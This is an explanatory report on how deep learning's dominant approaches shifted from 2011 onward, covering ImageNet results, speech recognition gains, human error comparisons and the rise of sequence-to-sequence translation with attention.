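# How deep learning's main approaches changed from 2011 to the mid-2020s, and whether the changes could have been predicted

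## What a paradigm in deep learning is and how the years are divided

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning, the part of artificial intelligence in which a program acquires a skill from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. It uses neural networks with many layers, and since the early 2010s it has produced most of the field's best-known results, including programs that recognise objects in photographs, translate between languages, beat champions at board games and hold conversations. Over those years researchers changed several times what they trained these networks to do, and on what data. At first they trained a network to assign one label to each input. Later they trained networks to produce whole sentences, to master games by playing against themselves, and to continue any piece of text. Since 2022 they have improved the text-trained networks further by trial and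 reward. Observers disagree about whether each change could have been predicted from the trends before it, and so about how far to trust the trends of the mid-2020s.

### Networks, losses and benchmarks

A neural network performs a long series of simple calculations. A photograph enters it as an array of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Each unit in the first layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, most often one that replaces negative values with zero. Each later layer does the same with the outputs of the layer before it, and the last layer gives one score for each possible answer. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compared the weights to knobs that determine which output the network gives for each input. A typical system of that time had hundreds of millions of weights. After training,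 the early layers of an image network usually respond to edges, later ones to arrangements of edges, and still later ones to parts of objects. In older systems, specialists had to design such detectors by hand.

Training sets the knobs. It needs a training set, which in the simplest case is a collection of inputs with the right answers attached, and a loss, a single number for how far the network's answers lie from the right ones. One common loss is the average squared error over the N training examples:

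L(w) = (1/N) × Σ (f(xₙ) − yₙ)²

Here w stands for all the weights, f(xₙ) for the network's output on example n, and yₙ for the right answer. The loss is zero only if the network gets every training example exactly right.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight, the program calculates how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss: w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. Backpropagation computes these rates for every weight by working backwards from the output, layer by layer. LeCun and colleagues describe the loss as a hilly landscape in which the negative of the gradient points in the direction of steepest descent. Most researchers in the late 1990s misjudged this method. They thought a network trained this way would get stuck in a valley where the loss was still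 high, but large networks rarely do.

A low training loss proves little, because a network can fit its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. The beginner's text *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) introduces this problem by its usual name, overfitting. Researchers therefore evaluate the network on a test set, made up of examples not used in training.

A benchmark is a test run as a public contest. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components: a learning problem, a standard split of the data into training and evaluation sets, a scoring rule, and a leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, where the problem is to read a handwritten digit from 0 to 9. The best methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy, or about thirteen mistakes on the 10,000 test images. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that even a much better method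 could score only slightly higher. The American defence research agency DARPA made this style of evaluation the norm in the late 1980s, after years of grand promises had left funders unable to tell whether the field was advancing.

A new approach to deep learning has usually won its following by getting the top score on a benchmark. Machine learning researchers put benchmark test sets on the internet for everyone, though statisticians would have kept them private. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did".

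### The approaches in one example

In supervised classification of photographs, people label a large number of images, and a network learns to give the right label the highest score. In an example from LeCun and colleagues, a network shown a picture of a Samoyed, a white, wolf-like dog breed, gave scores of 16 to Samoyed, 5.7 to papillon, 2.7 to Pomeranian and 0.4 to white wolf. The network always chooses from a fixed list of labels, which has 1,000 items in the best-known contest.

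Writing a caption is an example of structured prediction, in which the parts of the output depend on one another. The same review shows a network's attempt to caption another photograph, "A dog is standing on a hardwood floor." With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10³² possible strings of eight words, too many to list as labels. Instead, the network gives a probability to every possible first word. The system picks one word, feeds it back in, and repeats the process until the sentence ends. *Show and Tell* (2014), an early captioning system, combined a network of the kind that had succeeded at classifying images with a second one that wrote sentences. People still had to supply the captions used for training.

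Nobody can label every move in a board game with the right answer, so board games need a different method. In reinforcement learning, the program receives rewards for its actions. WildML's *Deep Learning ideas that have stood the test of time* explains that this differs from learning from labels because the program tries to maximize the sum of rewards over many steps, and each action affects what comes next. In self-play, the program plays against a copy or an earlier version of itself. A win counts as a reward, and training makes the choices that led to wins more likely, so the opponent improves along with the learner. Only computing power limits the number of games, but a computer must be able to check the game's rules and result.

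In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next word in a text. Given the start of the earlier example, "A dog is standing on a hardwood", it predicts the last word, and the text itself supplies the answer. Because nobody has to label the data, researchers can use any writing on the web. They then adapt the network to a narrower job, such as answering questions, by fine-tuning it on a smaller set of examples. They can also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers and human ratings or an automatic checker supply the reward. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, come from reinforcement learning.

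*Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) compares how much information different training signals carry. A label for one of N categories conveys at most log₂(N) bits, or about 10 bits for 1,000 categories. A reward also conveys only a few bits, and one that records only a win or loss conveys at most one bit for an entire game. Eight words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could carry up to 106 bits. The true figure is lower because words are partly predictable from their neighbours, but the text needs no labelling. This is a good argument for pretraining, though by 2021 pretraining was already the dominant approach in language processing.

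### What counts as a paradigm

In this report, a paradigm is a dominant combination of training signal, data source, typical task and an achievement that others copy. The term comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by the philosopher and historian Thomas Kuhn, who used it loosely enough to draw complaints at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Kuhn distinguishes a broad sense, the whole set of theories, instruments and values that a scientific community shares, from a narrow one, the exemplar. An exemplar is an admired solution that suggests new puzzles and how to solve them, and sets the standard for judging the results. The "achievement that others copy" in this report's definition is an exemplar.

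In the broad sense, all of deep learning is probably one paradigm. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats it as one, alongside symbolic AI (programs that manipulate explicit symbols by formal rules) and classical statistical learning. On this view, the changes since 2011 are changes of exemplar within a tradition that has used neural networks and gradient descent throughout.

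*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) looks for Kuhn's pattern at the broader level of model-types, such as deep learning or decision trees, and finds much of it there. Commitment to a model-type influences which problems researchers choose, limits their search for solutions to adjustments of the favoured method, and draws money into the tools and hardware that the method needs. The comparison fails on theory, because a model-type, unlike Newton's laws, is not a set of hypotheses about the world.

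Two further differences from Kuhn matter for prediction. In Kuhn's account, a revolution follows a crisis in which anomalies pile up until scientists lose confidence in the old way, so an observer would have warning signs to watch for. Captioning, by contrast, arose because classification worked well enough to build on. Kuhn also held that revolutions are not cumulative and that some earlier explanations disappear in them, whereas the newer approaches to deep learning mostly incorporated the older ones in full.

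Kuhn's most disputed idea, that rival paradigms lack a common measure, has a counterpart in deep learning. Dotan and Milli argue that the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, showed that deep networks were better and also moved the field towards judging methods where data and computing power are plentiful. Deep networks do best under those conditions, while other methods often did better on small data sets. If a new approach influences how methods are judged, part of any jump in the scores may come from the change in judging.

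### The periods and their rivals

Each period starts when its approach began to set leading results: supervised classification from 2011, structured prediction from 2014, self-play from about 2015, pretraining from 2018, and reinforcement learning on pretrained models from 2022. None of these periods ended when the next began. Pretraining is the clearest example of this overlap, because it was in use well before 2018. Around 2006 researchers revived interest in deep networks by training layers on unlabelled data first. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, note that labelled data sets then grew and pure supervised learning overtook this approach for about a decade. Pretraining returned in 2018 on a far larger scale. Self-play fits the definition of a paradigm least well, because it led in games but never became the ordinary way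 to use a deep network. It is listed separately because both its training signal and its data differ from those of the approaches around it.

Other writers divide the same history differently. Tea Pearce's *Machine Learning Eras and their Bottlenecks* separates three eras by the obstacle that limited each one. Jack Morris's essay, reprinted by Freethink as *There are no new ideas in AI*, links each of four breakthroughs to a source of data that nobody had used at scale before. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, in Astral Codex Ten, lists the major discoveries that led to today's language models. Dhar's *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) starts from Kuhn and classifies systems by where their knowledge comes from.

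Bommasani and colleagues use two scales. Emergence is the degree to which behaviour arises from training rather than from explicit design. Homogenisation is the degree to which the same methods serve every application. They call a model a "foundation model" if it is trained on broad data and people can adapt it to many tasks. The terms "Transformer" and "RLHF" also recur in these schemes. The Transformer is a 2017 network design that relates every word in a passage to the others, and RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

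| Division | Steps | What counts as a shift | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce, *Machine Learning Eras and their Bottlenecks* | Shallow learning (2000s); supervised deep learning (2010s); self-supervised Transformers (2020s) | A new approach avoids the old bottleneck: hand-made features, then labelled data | Self-play; any separate place for structured prediction. RLHF is a repair within the third era |
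| Morris, Freethink | Deep networks (2012); Transformers and language models (2017–18); RLHF (2022); reasoning (2024) | First use at scale of a data source: ImageNet, web text, human ratings, automatic checkers | Self-play; translation and captioning |
| Alexander, Astral Codex Ten | Neural networks (1950s); multi-layer networks (1967); modern deep learning (2010); Transformer (2017); RLHF and chatbots (2022); long working before an answer (2024) | A discovery in the direct ancestry of today's language models | Side branches such as self-play; backpropagation |
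| Dhar | Expert systems; machine learning; deep learning; general intelligence (pretrained models) | A wider source of knowledge: human experts, then databases, then raw images and sound, then "everything" | Self-play; structured prediction; reasoning models, which came after its 2023 date |
| Bommasani and colleagues | Machine learning (1990s); deep learning (about 2010); foundation models (end of 2018) | More emerges from training (the procedure, then features, then abilities) and more becomes uniform (algorithms, then architectures, then the model itself) | Self-play as a stage; structured prediction; everything after 2021 |

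All five schemes include the rise of deep learning and the turn to large pretrained models, so those two shifts do not depend on one author's taste. Their dates are less certain. Alexander dates modern deep learning from 2010, while *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) starts from a conference in December 2012. For pretraining, Alexander and Morris use the invention of the Transformer in 2017. Bommasani and colleagues use adoption, since self-supervised language models were one subarea of language research before 2019 and the basis of nearly all of it afterwards. The year 2018 falls between the invention and the general adoption.

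The essay leaves out self-play because it follows the line of research that led to language models, even though self-play meets Morris's own test, since games that a program generates are a new source of data. Alexander's list has a similar slant and leaves out backpropagation, without which that research would have stopped early. Someone writing in 2016 could not have known which approach would win, so covering only the winning one makes the route look easier to foresee than it was.

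Counting shifts is even riskier, because any estimate of how often paradigms change rests on a handful of cases and on someone's choice of what to count. After the arrival of deep learning, Pearce, Dhar, and Bommasani and colleagues each count one further shift, Morris and Alexander count three, and the periods used here have four. The gaps in Alexander's list since 2010 are seven, five and two years, which looks like acceleration, but the gaps between the five periods here are three, one, three and four years and show no such trend.

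Researchers also disagree about what caused the changes. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, treat 2012 to 2021 as a single deep learning era and argue that deep learning won because it had large data sets and better computing technology, without any major intellectual advance. Schneider (2022), in *Foundation models in brief*, likewise attributes the success of foundation models to their size and data, and Morris holds that the underlying mechanisms existed by the 1990s. But LeCun and colleagues credit the 2012 result partly to new techniques, including a way to prevent overfitting, as well as to fast graphics processors. The cause matters for prediction because forecasters can measure data and computing power in advance, but not an idea that nobody has had yet.

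Several kinds of evidence can help settle this. Records of scores can show when one method overtook another and whether progress sped up, although, as Freiesleben and Zezulka stress, a score measures performance only on one data set and one problem, and any broader conclusion needs further assumptions. Measurements of computing power show how much a result used, and tests that give an old method the new resources can separate the effect of the method from that of the resources. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating a model's error to its size, data or computing power, show how regular progress is within one paradigm, but they contain no term for the arrival of another. Paper counts, citations and interviews show when researchers changed course and why they say they did. Forecasts recorded beforehand test foresight most directly, provided they were specific enough to turn out wrong.

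## Landmark systems for supervised classification, 2011 to 2015

In speech recognition, deep networks overtook the established method in 2009 and 2010, before the 2012 photograph contest made them famous. A typical speech recogniser of 2010 had two statistical parts. A hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of unseen states, handled the order and timing of the sounds. A Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a blend of bell-shaped clusters, scored how well each short slice of sound fitted each state. Researchers replaced only the mixture model, using a deep network that took in several neighbouring slices at once and gave a probability to each of several thousand states. The network was therefore a classifier, and the rest of the system still turned its outputs into words.

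*Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) tested deep neural networks on Switchboard, a public benchmark of recorded telephone calls. The word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken, fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. Groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM then pooled their results on five tasks in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012).

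| Task | Hours of training speech | Error, old method | Error, deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, first test set | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Switchboard, second test set | 309 | 23.6% | 16.1% |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Bing voice search (share of sentences with an error) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 (old method: far more) | 16.0% | 12.3% |
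| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |

The gains ranged from 7% fewer errors on broadcast news to a third fewer on Switchboard. To match the network on the first Switchboard test, the old method needed about 2,000 hours of speech and several passes over each recording. The joint paper also breaks down the Switchboard gain. A network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) had an error rate of 29.4%, worse than the old method. Using neighbouring slices of sound lowered the rate to 25.7%. Using seven hidden layers, with about the same total number of weights, lowered it to 19.6%, so depth itself helped. Smaller refinements lowered it further. Later work soon widened the lead, and *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Seide, 2013) reported a relative error reduction of over 40% on Switchboard.

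Neural networks had an early win in image classification at the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a 2011 contest with more than 50,000 pictures of road signs in 43 classes. A network from a team at the Swiss institute IDSIA got 99.46% of the test images right. *Man vs. Computer*, the organisers' report by Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, gives 96.14% for the best entry without a neural network. Thirty-two human volunteers, each with a different batch of 400 images, averaged 98.84%. The organisers then picked the best of eight candidates to label all 12,630 test images, and that person scored 99.22%. The images were often blurred or badly lit, and the volunteers had no practice with such pictures. The network also made different kinds of mistakes from people, and more than 15% of its errors came from a single overexposed right-of-way sign photographed repeatedly from a passing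 car. On the leaderboard that the Institut für Neuroinformatik kept open afterwards, a later network reached 99.71%.

*Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) showed that the same method also worked well on images other than road signs. It cut the error on a set of handwritten Chinese characters from 10.01% to 6.5%. With 3,755 classes and about 939,000 training images, that task was close in scale to the ImageNet contest, although the pictures were much simpler. The report appeared in February 2012, months before the ImageNet result, so anyone who followed these smaller benchmarks had some warning.

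### How an image classifier works

The traffic-sign network receives a colour picture as three grids of 48 by 48 numbers. In the first layer, each filter covers a patch of 7 by 7 pixels in all three grids, which takes 147 weights. The program multiplies each number in the patch by its weight, adds up the results, and repeats this at every position where the patch fits. This operation, called convolution, produces a new grid of 42 by 42 numbers, with high values wherever the picture contains the pattern that the filter detects. The layer has 100 filters, so it has 14,700 weights. If every position had its own weights, the layer would need about 26 million and would have to learn to detect the same edge separately at each position.

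Pooling then keeps only the largest number in each 2-by-2 block, which shrinks the grids to 21 by 21. After two more rounds of convolution and pooling, 250 grids of 3 by 3 remain. A layer of 300 ordinary units combines them, and a last layer gives 43 scores, one for each kind of sign.

Between these steps, each number passes through a non-linear function. Cireşan and colleagues used an S-shaped curve, the usual choice at the time, which is almost flat at both ends. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive layers, so the correction that reaches the early layers of a deep network can shrink to almost nothing. The rectified linear unit, f(x) = max(0, x), has a slope of 1 for every positive input. *Deep Learning for AI* calls it a pleasant surprise that this function made deep networks easy to train without first training each layer on unlabelled data.

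Softmax turns the final scores x into probabilities p, and cross-entropy measures how far those lie from the right answer:

pⱼ = exp(xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(xₖ)

C = −Σⱼ dⱼ log pⱼ

Here dⱼ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others, so the loss C is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct class. Suppose there are only three signs, stop, yield and no entry, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the sign is a stop sign, the loss is −ln 0.665 = 0.41. If it is a no-entry sign, the loss is 2.41. The rate at which the loss changes with each score is pⱼ − dⱼ. When the correct class is stop, these rates are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090, so a step of gradient descent raises the stop score and lowers the other two.

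Two further ingredients made large versions practical. One was dropout, which reduces overfitting by switching off a random half of the units in a layer for each training example. Each unit then has to detect something useful without relying on particular other units. During testing all units are active, with their outputs halved to compensate. The other was the graphics processor, a chip built for video games that carries out thousands of simple calculations at once. Convolution consists almost entirely of such calculations. Cireşan and colleagues reported a speed-up of 50 to 100 times over ordinary code, on top of processors that were already more than 60,000 times faster than those of the early 1990s. Their 25 traffic-sign networks, whose predictions they averaged, took 37 hours to train on four graphics cards. Training on the Chinese characters would have taken over a year without the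 cards.

### AlexNet and the 2012 ImageNet contest

ImageNet holds more than 14 million photographs, sorted by the nouns they illustrate. From 2010 its creators ran a yearly contest using a subset with 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules. Entrants ran their systems on 100,000 test images with secret labels and could name up to five classes for each image. An answer was correct if it included the official label. Several guesses were allowed because a photograph often shows several objects but has only one official label. The top-5 error is the share of images answered incorrectly under this rule.

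The best entries of 2010 and 2011 fed hand-designed features to a comparatively simple classifier and had error rates of 28.2% and 25.8%. In 2012 the winner had an error rate of 16.4%, and the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the winning network, which was built in Toronto and became known as AlexNet after Alex Krizhevsky. It had five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and about 60 million weights. It used rectified linear units and dropout, and took five to six days to train on two graphics cards.

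Many accounts give AlexNet's error as 15.3% rather than 16.4%, and both figures are correct. The team got 16.4% by averaging five networks trained only on the contest's own images. To get 15.3%, they added two networks that they had first trained on the whole autumn 2011 release of ImageNet, about 15 million images, and then fine-tuned on the contest's classes. The Tokyo team used only the contest's images, so its 26.2% should be compared with 16.4%. Russakovsky and colleagues give 99.9% confidence intervals of 16.0% to 16.8% for AlexNet and 25.7% to 26.7% for the runner-up, so the gap of almost ten percentage points was far too large to be luck. It is harder to tell whether AlexNet broke the trend, because there had been only two earlier contests, but AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at three to six years of previous progress.

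Little in AlexNet was new in principle. *Deep Learning for AI*, co-written by one of AlexNet's creators, describes it as basically the kind of convolutional network that LeCun's group had developed for many years, with a few novelties. The paper gives most of the credit to the labelled images and to Krizhevsky's efficient use of graphics processors.

### From AlexNet to ResNet

Almost every team switched to convolutional networks within a year, and the winning error kept falling.

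| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and University of Illinois | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |

The organisers changed some of the classes in 2011 and 2012, so the first rows are only roughly comparable with the later ones. The data stayed the same from 2012, and the winners cut the error by more than three quarters in three years. Much of that improvement came from using deeper networks. AlexNet had eight layers with weights, the 2014 runner-up VGG had up to 19, and ResNet had 152.

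Adding more layers eventually stopped improving networks. Very deep networks did worse than shallower ones even on their training images, so the cause was gradient descent failing to find good weights, not overfitting. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) solved this with a small change. In its network, a block of layers receives an input x, computes a function F(x), and passes on x + F(x). The block only has to learn a correction to its input. If no correction would help, the weights can shrink towards zero and x passes through unchanged, so extra layers should do little harm. The addition also gives backpropagation a direct path to the early layers. Several such networks, with their predictions averaged, won the 2015 contest, and the design also won four contests that year for locating and outlining objects.

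By then, the classification contest left little room for improvement. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error rate in 2017 as 2.25%, and the organisers retired the task after that year's contest.

### The human error estimate

The common claim that computers overtook people at recognising objects in 2015 relies on a human error rate of 5.1%, which comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test image beside the list of 1,000 classes, each with 13 example pictures. Untrained people did badly, mostly because they did not know which classes existed, so the researchers used two annotators who practised first. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute. This annotator's error rate was 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. The other practised on only 100 images and had an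 error rate of 12.0% on 258 test images.

People with no practice do far worse. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technical progress, asked five people to try the task, and they got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81% (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, 2020). By that measure, AlexNet had already passed the ordinary person in 2012.

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first published error rate below 5.1%, at 4.94%. It came from the same Microsoft group that built ResNet later that year. *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits ResNet with being first, but ResNet came ten months later. The 5.1% came from one well-practised person, who made about 77 mistakes on 1,500 images, and chance in the choice of images could have moved that rate by a percentage point either way. The 4.94% result was therefore a tie with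 that person. ResNet's 3.57% was a real lead over that person, though probably not over two people working together, since both annotators were wrong on only 2.4% of the 204 images they both labelled.

GoogLeNet and the first annotator also made different kinds of mistake. More than a third of the annotator's errors involved telling apart similar animals, in a test with over 120 breeds of dog. GoogLeNet rarely made such errors, but it had trouble with small or thin objects, photographs with colour filters, and drawings and toys, all of which gave the annotator almost no trouble. "Delving Deep into Rectifiers", which reported the 4.94% error rate, warns that its result does not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general.

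### What a winning entry proves

Thousands of researchers tuned their systems against the same ImageNet images for years, so their scores might have reflected the quirks of those images. To check this, Recht and colleagues collected new test images for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing networks on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the networks ranked in almost exactly the same order, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new test. The newest networks lost the least accuracy, whereas they should have lost the most if researchers had merely been fitting the old test images.

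A win in the contest is therefore good evidence that one method is better than another on this kind of photograph. The score itself is a poor measure of absolute skill, because scores were much lower on a careful attempt to recreate the test. Comparisons with a human error rate rely on the score itself, so they are less reliable than the ranking of systems.

A win also does not show which part of a system was responsible for it. AlexNet combined a deep convolutional design with rectified units, dropout, fast hardware and an average of several networks. The organisers separated the effects of data and methods for one team in a related contest, where systems had to find every object in a picture. Between 2013 and 2014 the training set grew, and the University of Amsterdam's score rose from 22.6% to 32.0%. The 2013 system, retrained on the larger set, reached 26.3%, so more data accounted for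 about two fifths of the team's gain and better methods for the rest.

### Why labelled data became the limit

AlexNet was already short of labels. Its 1.2 million labels carried about 10 bits each, or at most 12 million bits in total, while the network had 60 million weights to set. This shortage is why the team needed dropout, and why most teams also trained on shifted or distorted copies of each picture. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs, Cireşan and colleagues cut a single network's error from 28% to 20% just by shifting the training images by up to 5%. But such copies still show the same objects, and larger networks needed new examples.

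New examples took human time to label. At the practised annotator's pace of one image a minute, 1.2 million images would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. The organisers instead hired crowd workers online and asked them simpler questions, such as whether a picture contained a given object. Even so, they could not afford to have every object in every picture marked, and the workers often confused similar species of bird. Russakovsky and colleagues predicted that with billions of images it would become impossible to get even one clean label for each.

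Unlabelled photographs and recordings were plentiful, but in 2012 they did not seem to help much. In the Bing voice-search task, pretraining on extra unlabelled speech raised the share of correct sentences only from 69.6% to 69.8%, while the same amount of extra labelled speech raised it to 71.7%. On Switchboard, pretraining cut the error by less than one percentage point. Cireşan and colleagues set records without pretraining. Their group and Hinton's both expected pretraining to matter more where labels were scarce, and Hinton and colleagues named languages with little transcribed speech as the most likely case.

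## Landmark systems for structured prediction, 2014 to 2017

Labels take human time to make, but translators had already produced them for machine translation, because parliaments and international bodies publish the same documents in several languages. The 2014 contest at WMT, a yearly workshop on machine translation, offered 850 million words of matched English and French text, about half of it from the United Nations. A network that learns from such pairs has to produce a whole sentence.

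There are 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word sentences in a 10,000-word vocabulary, so a network cannot score each one as if it were a label. Choosing each word separately avoids this problem but ignores how the words depend on one another. Sutton and McCallum's *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* (2010) illustrates this dependence with the task of finding names in text. "New York" is a place but "New York Times" is an organisation, so the label for "York" has to fit the labels around it.

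Conditional random fields, which date from *Conditional Random Fields* (2001), were a popular solution before deep networks. They score a complete output y for an input x by multiplying local factors Ψ, each of which covers only a few of the labels:

p(y|x) = (1/Z(x)) × Πₐ Ψₐ(yₐ, x)

Z(x) is the sum of this product over every possible output, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. If each label depends only on its neighbours, a program can compute Z(x) exactly by working along the sentence. At each step it has to consider 16 pairs if there are four labels (person, place, organisation and other), but 100 million if the labels are words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Factors that cover only neighbouring words also could not make a verb agree with a subject ten words earlier.

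The translation networks of 2014 used the chain rule of probability instead:

p(y|x) = Πₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

This equation holds for any probability distribution, so it requires no assumptions about which words depend on which. Each factor is an ordinary classification of the next word, with a softmax over 10,000 options, and a 20-word sentence needs only 20 such classifications. If a network gives the three words of a correct translation probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the whole translation has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. The loss is −ln 0.18 = 1.71, the sum of the cross-entropy losses for the three words.

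The difficulty is now finding the most probable sentence, because it may not begin with the most probable first word. Beam search keeps a few partial sentences, extends each with every possible next word, and discards all but the most probable few.

### Sequence-to-sequence learning

A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each word: hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁). Simple versions lose information over long sequences. Long short-term memory (LSTM), a 1997 design, adds memory cells that can hold a value over many steps.

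*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) joined two LSTMs, an encoder and a decoder, to translate English into French. The encoder reads the English sentence and ends with a state of 8,000 numbers. The decoder starts from that state and writes the French sentence word by word, as a captioning network does. It chooses each word from a vocabulary of 80,000. During training, the decoder receives the correct previous words, and backpropagation runs through both networks. Training on 12 million sentence pairs took about ten days on eight graphics processors.

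Researchers usually measured translation quality with BLEU, which compares a translation with one by a human translator:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of words in the machine's translation that also occur in the human one, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same shares for sequences of two, three and four words. B is a penalty for translations that are too short. Suppose the human wrote "A dog is standing on a hardwood floor" and the machine wrote "A dog is standing on a wooden floor". The shares are 7/8, 5/7, 4/6 and 3/5, their product is 0.25, and BLEU is 0.71, or 71 on the usual scale of 100. A reasonable choice of word has lowered the score by 29 points. Researchers pool the counts over a whole test set, which partly evens out such penalties. Human judgement remains the gold standard, according to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*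 (2026), but it is slow and expensive, and raters differ in skill and leniency.

One of Sutskever and colleagues' networks scored 30.59 on the WMT English–French test, and five averaged together scored 34.81. Phrase-based translation, the dominant older method, joins short stretches of text using many separately tuned parts. A standard phrase-based system scored 33.30 and the best one scored 37.0. The 34.81 was therefore about two points below the best phrase-based score, although *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) describes it as equal to the best results without neural networks.

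Feeding in the English words in reverse order raised the translation score by a surprising amount, from 25.9 to 30.6. Reversal puts the first English words close to the first French words, which makes the connection between them easier to learn by gradient descent.

### Attention

The encoder has to pack every sentence, however long, into the same number of values. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this was a bottleneck and gave the decoder access to the whole input at every step. Their encoder reads the sentence in both directions and keeps a separate list of numbers hⱼ for each word j. Before the decoder writes word i, a small network scores each hⱼ against the decoder's current state. Softmax turns the scores into weights αᵢⱼ, and the decoder receives the weighted average cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ. Gradient descent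 trains the scoring network along with the rest, so people don't have to label which French word matches which English one.

The weights show that the network learned to handle differences in word order between English and French. When it translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it placed the weight for "zone" on "Area", then moved back to "Economic" for "économique" and to "European" for "européenne".

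Bahdanau and colleagues trained translation networks with and without attention on the same data. Attention raised BLEU from 17.82 to 26.75, and longer training raised it to 28.45. This was still below the standard phrase-based system's score, mostly because the network's vocabulary was limited to 30,000 words in each language. On sentences without unknown words, the longer-trained network scored 36.15, against 35.63 for the phrase-based system.

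Both papers appeared in September 2014. The controlled comparison was a better guide to what came next than the papers' best scores, which favored the design without attention, 34.81 to 28.45. Bahdanau and colleagues found that translations without attention became rapidly worse as sentences grew, but Sutskever and colleagues reported no such trouble, possibly because their model had a larger state and read the input in reverse. A Google talk at IWSLT (2017), a translation workshop, still listed long sentences as the weakness that attention had removed.

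### Google's system and its human ratings

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) combined attention with eight LSTM layers in each half of the network and added shortcut connections like those in ResNet. It split rare words into pieces, such as "fe" and "ud" for "feud", to handle unknown words. A single network scored 38.95 on English–French, above the best phrase-based system. *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016) announced the system in September 2016, ten years after Google Translate launched with phrase-based translation.

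The company also asked people fluent in both languages to rate translations of 500 sentences for each language pair, on a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human translator | Improvement Google reported | Improvement if 6 is the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% | 49% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% | 34% |
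| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% | 28% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% | 28% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% | 31% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% | 25% |

Wu and colleagues summarised these ratings as a 60% reduction in translation errors. Their percentages measure how much of the gap between the phrase-based system and human translators the network closed. Human translators also scored below the maximum of 6, and the network closed between 25% and 49% of the gap between the phrase-based system and a perfect score. The sentences were also short and isolated, which favours machine translation. Even so, raters scored the network above the phrase-based system in all six translation directions, so its lead did not depend on BLEU.

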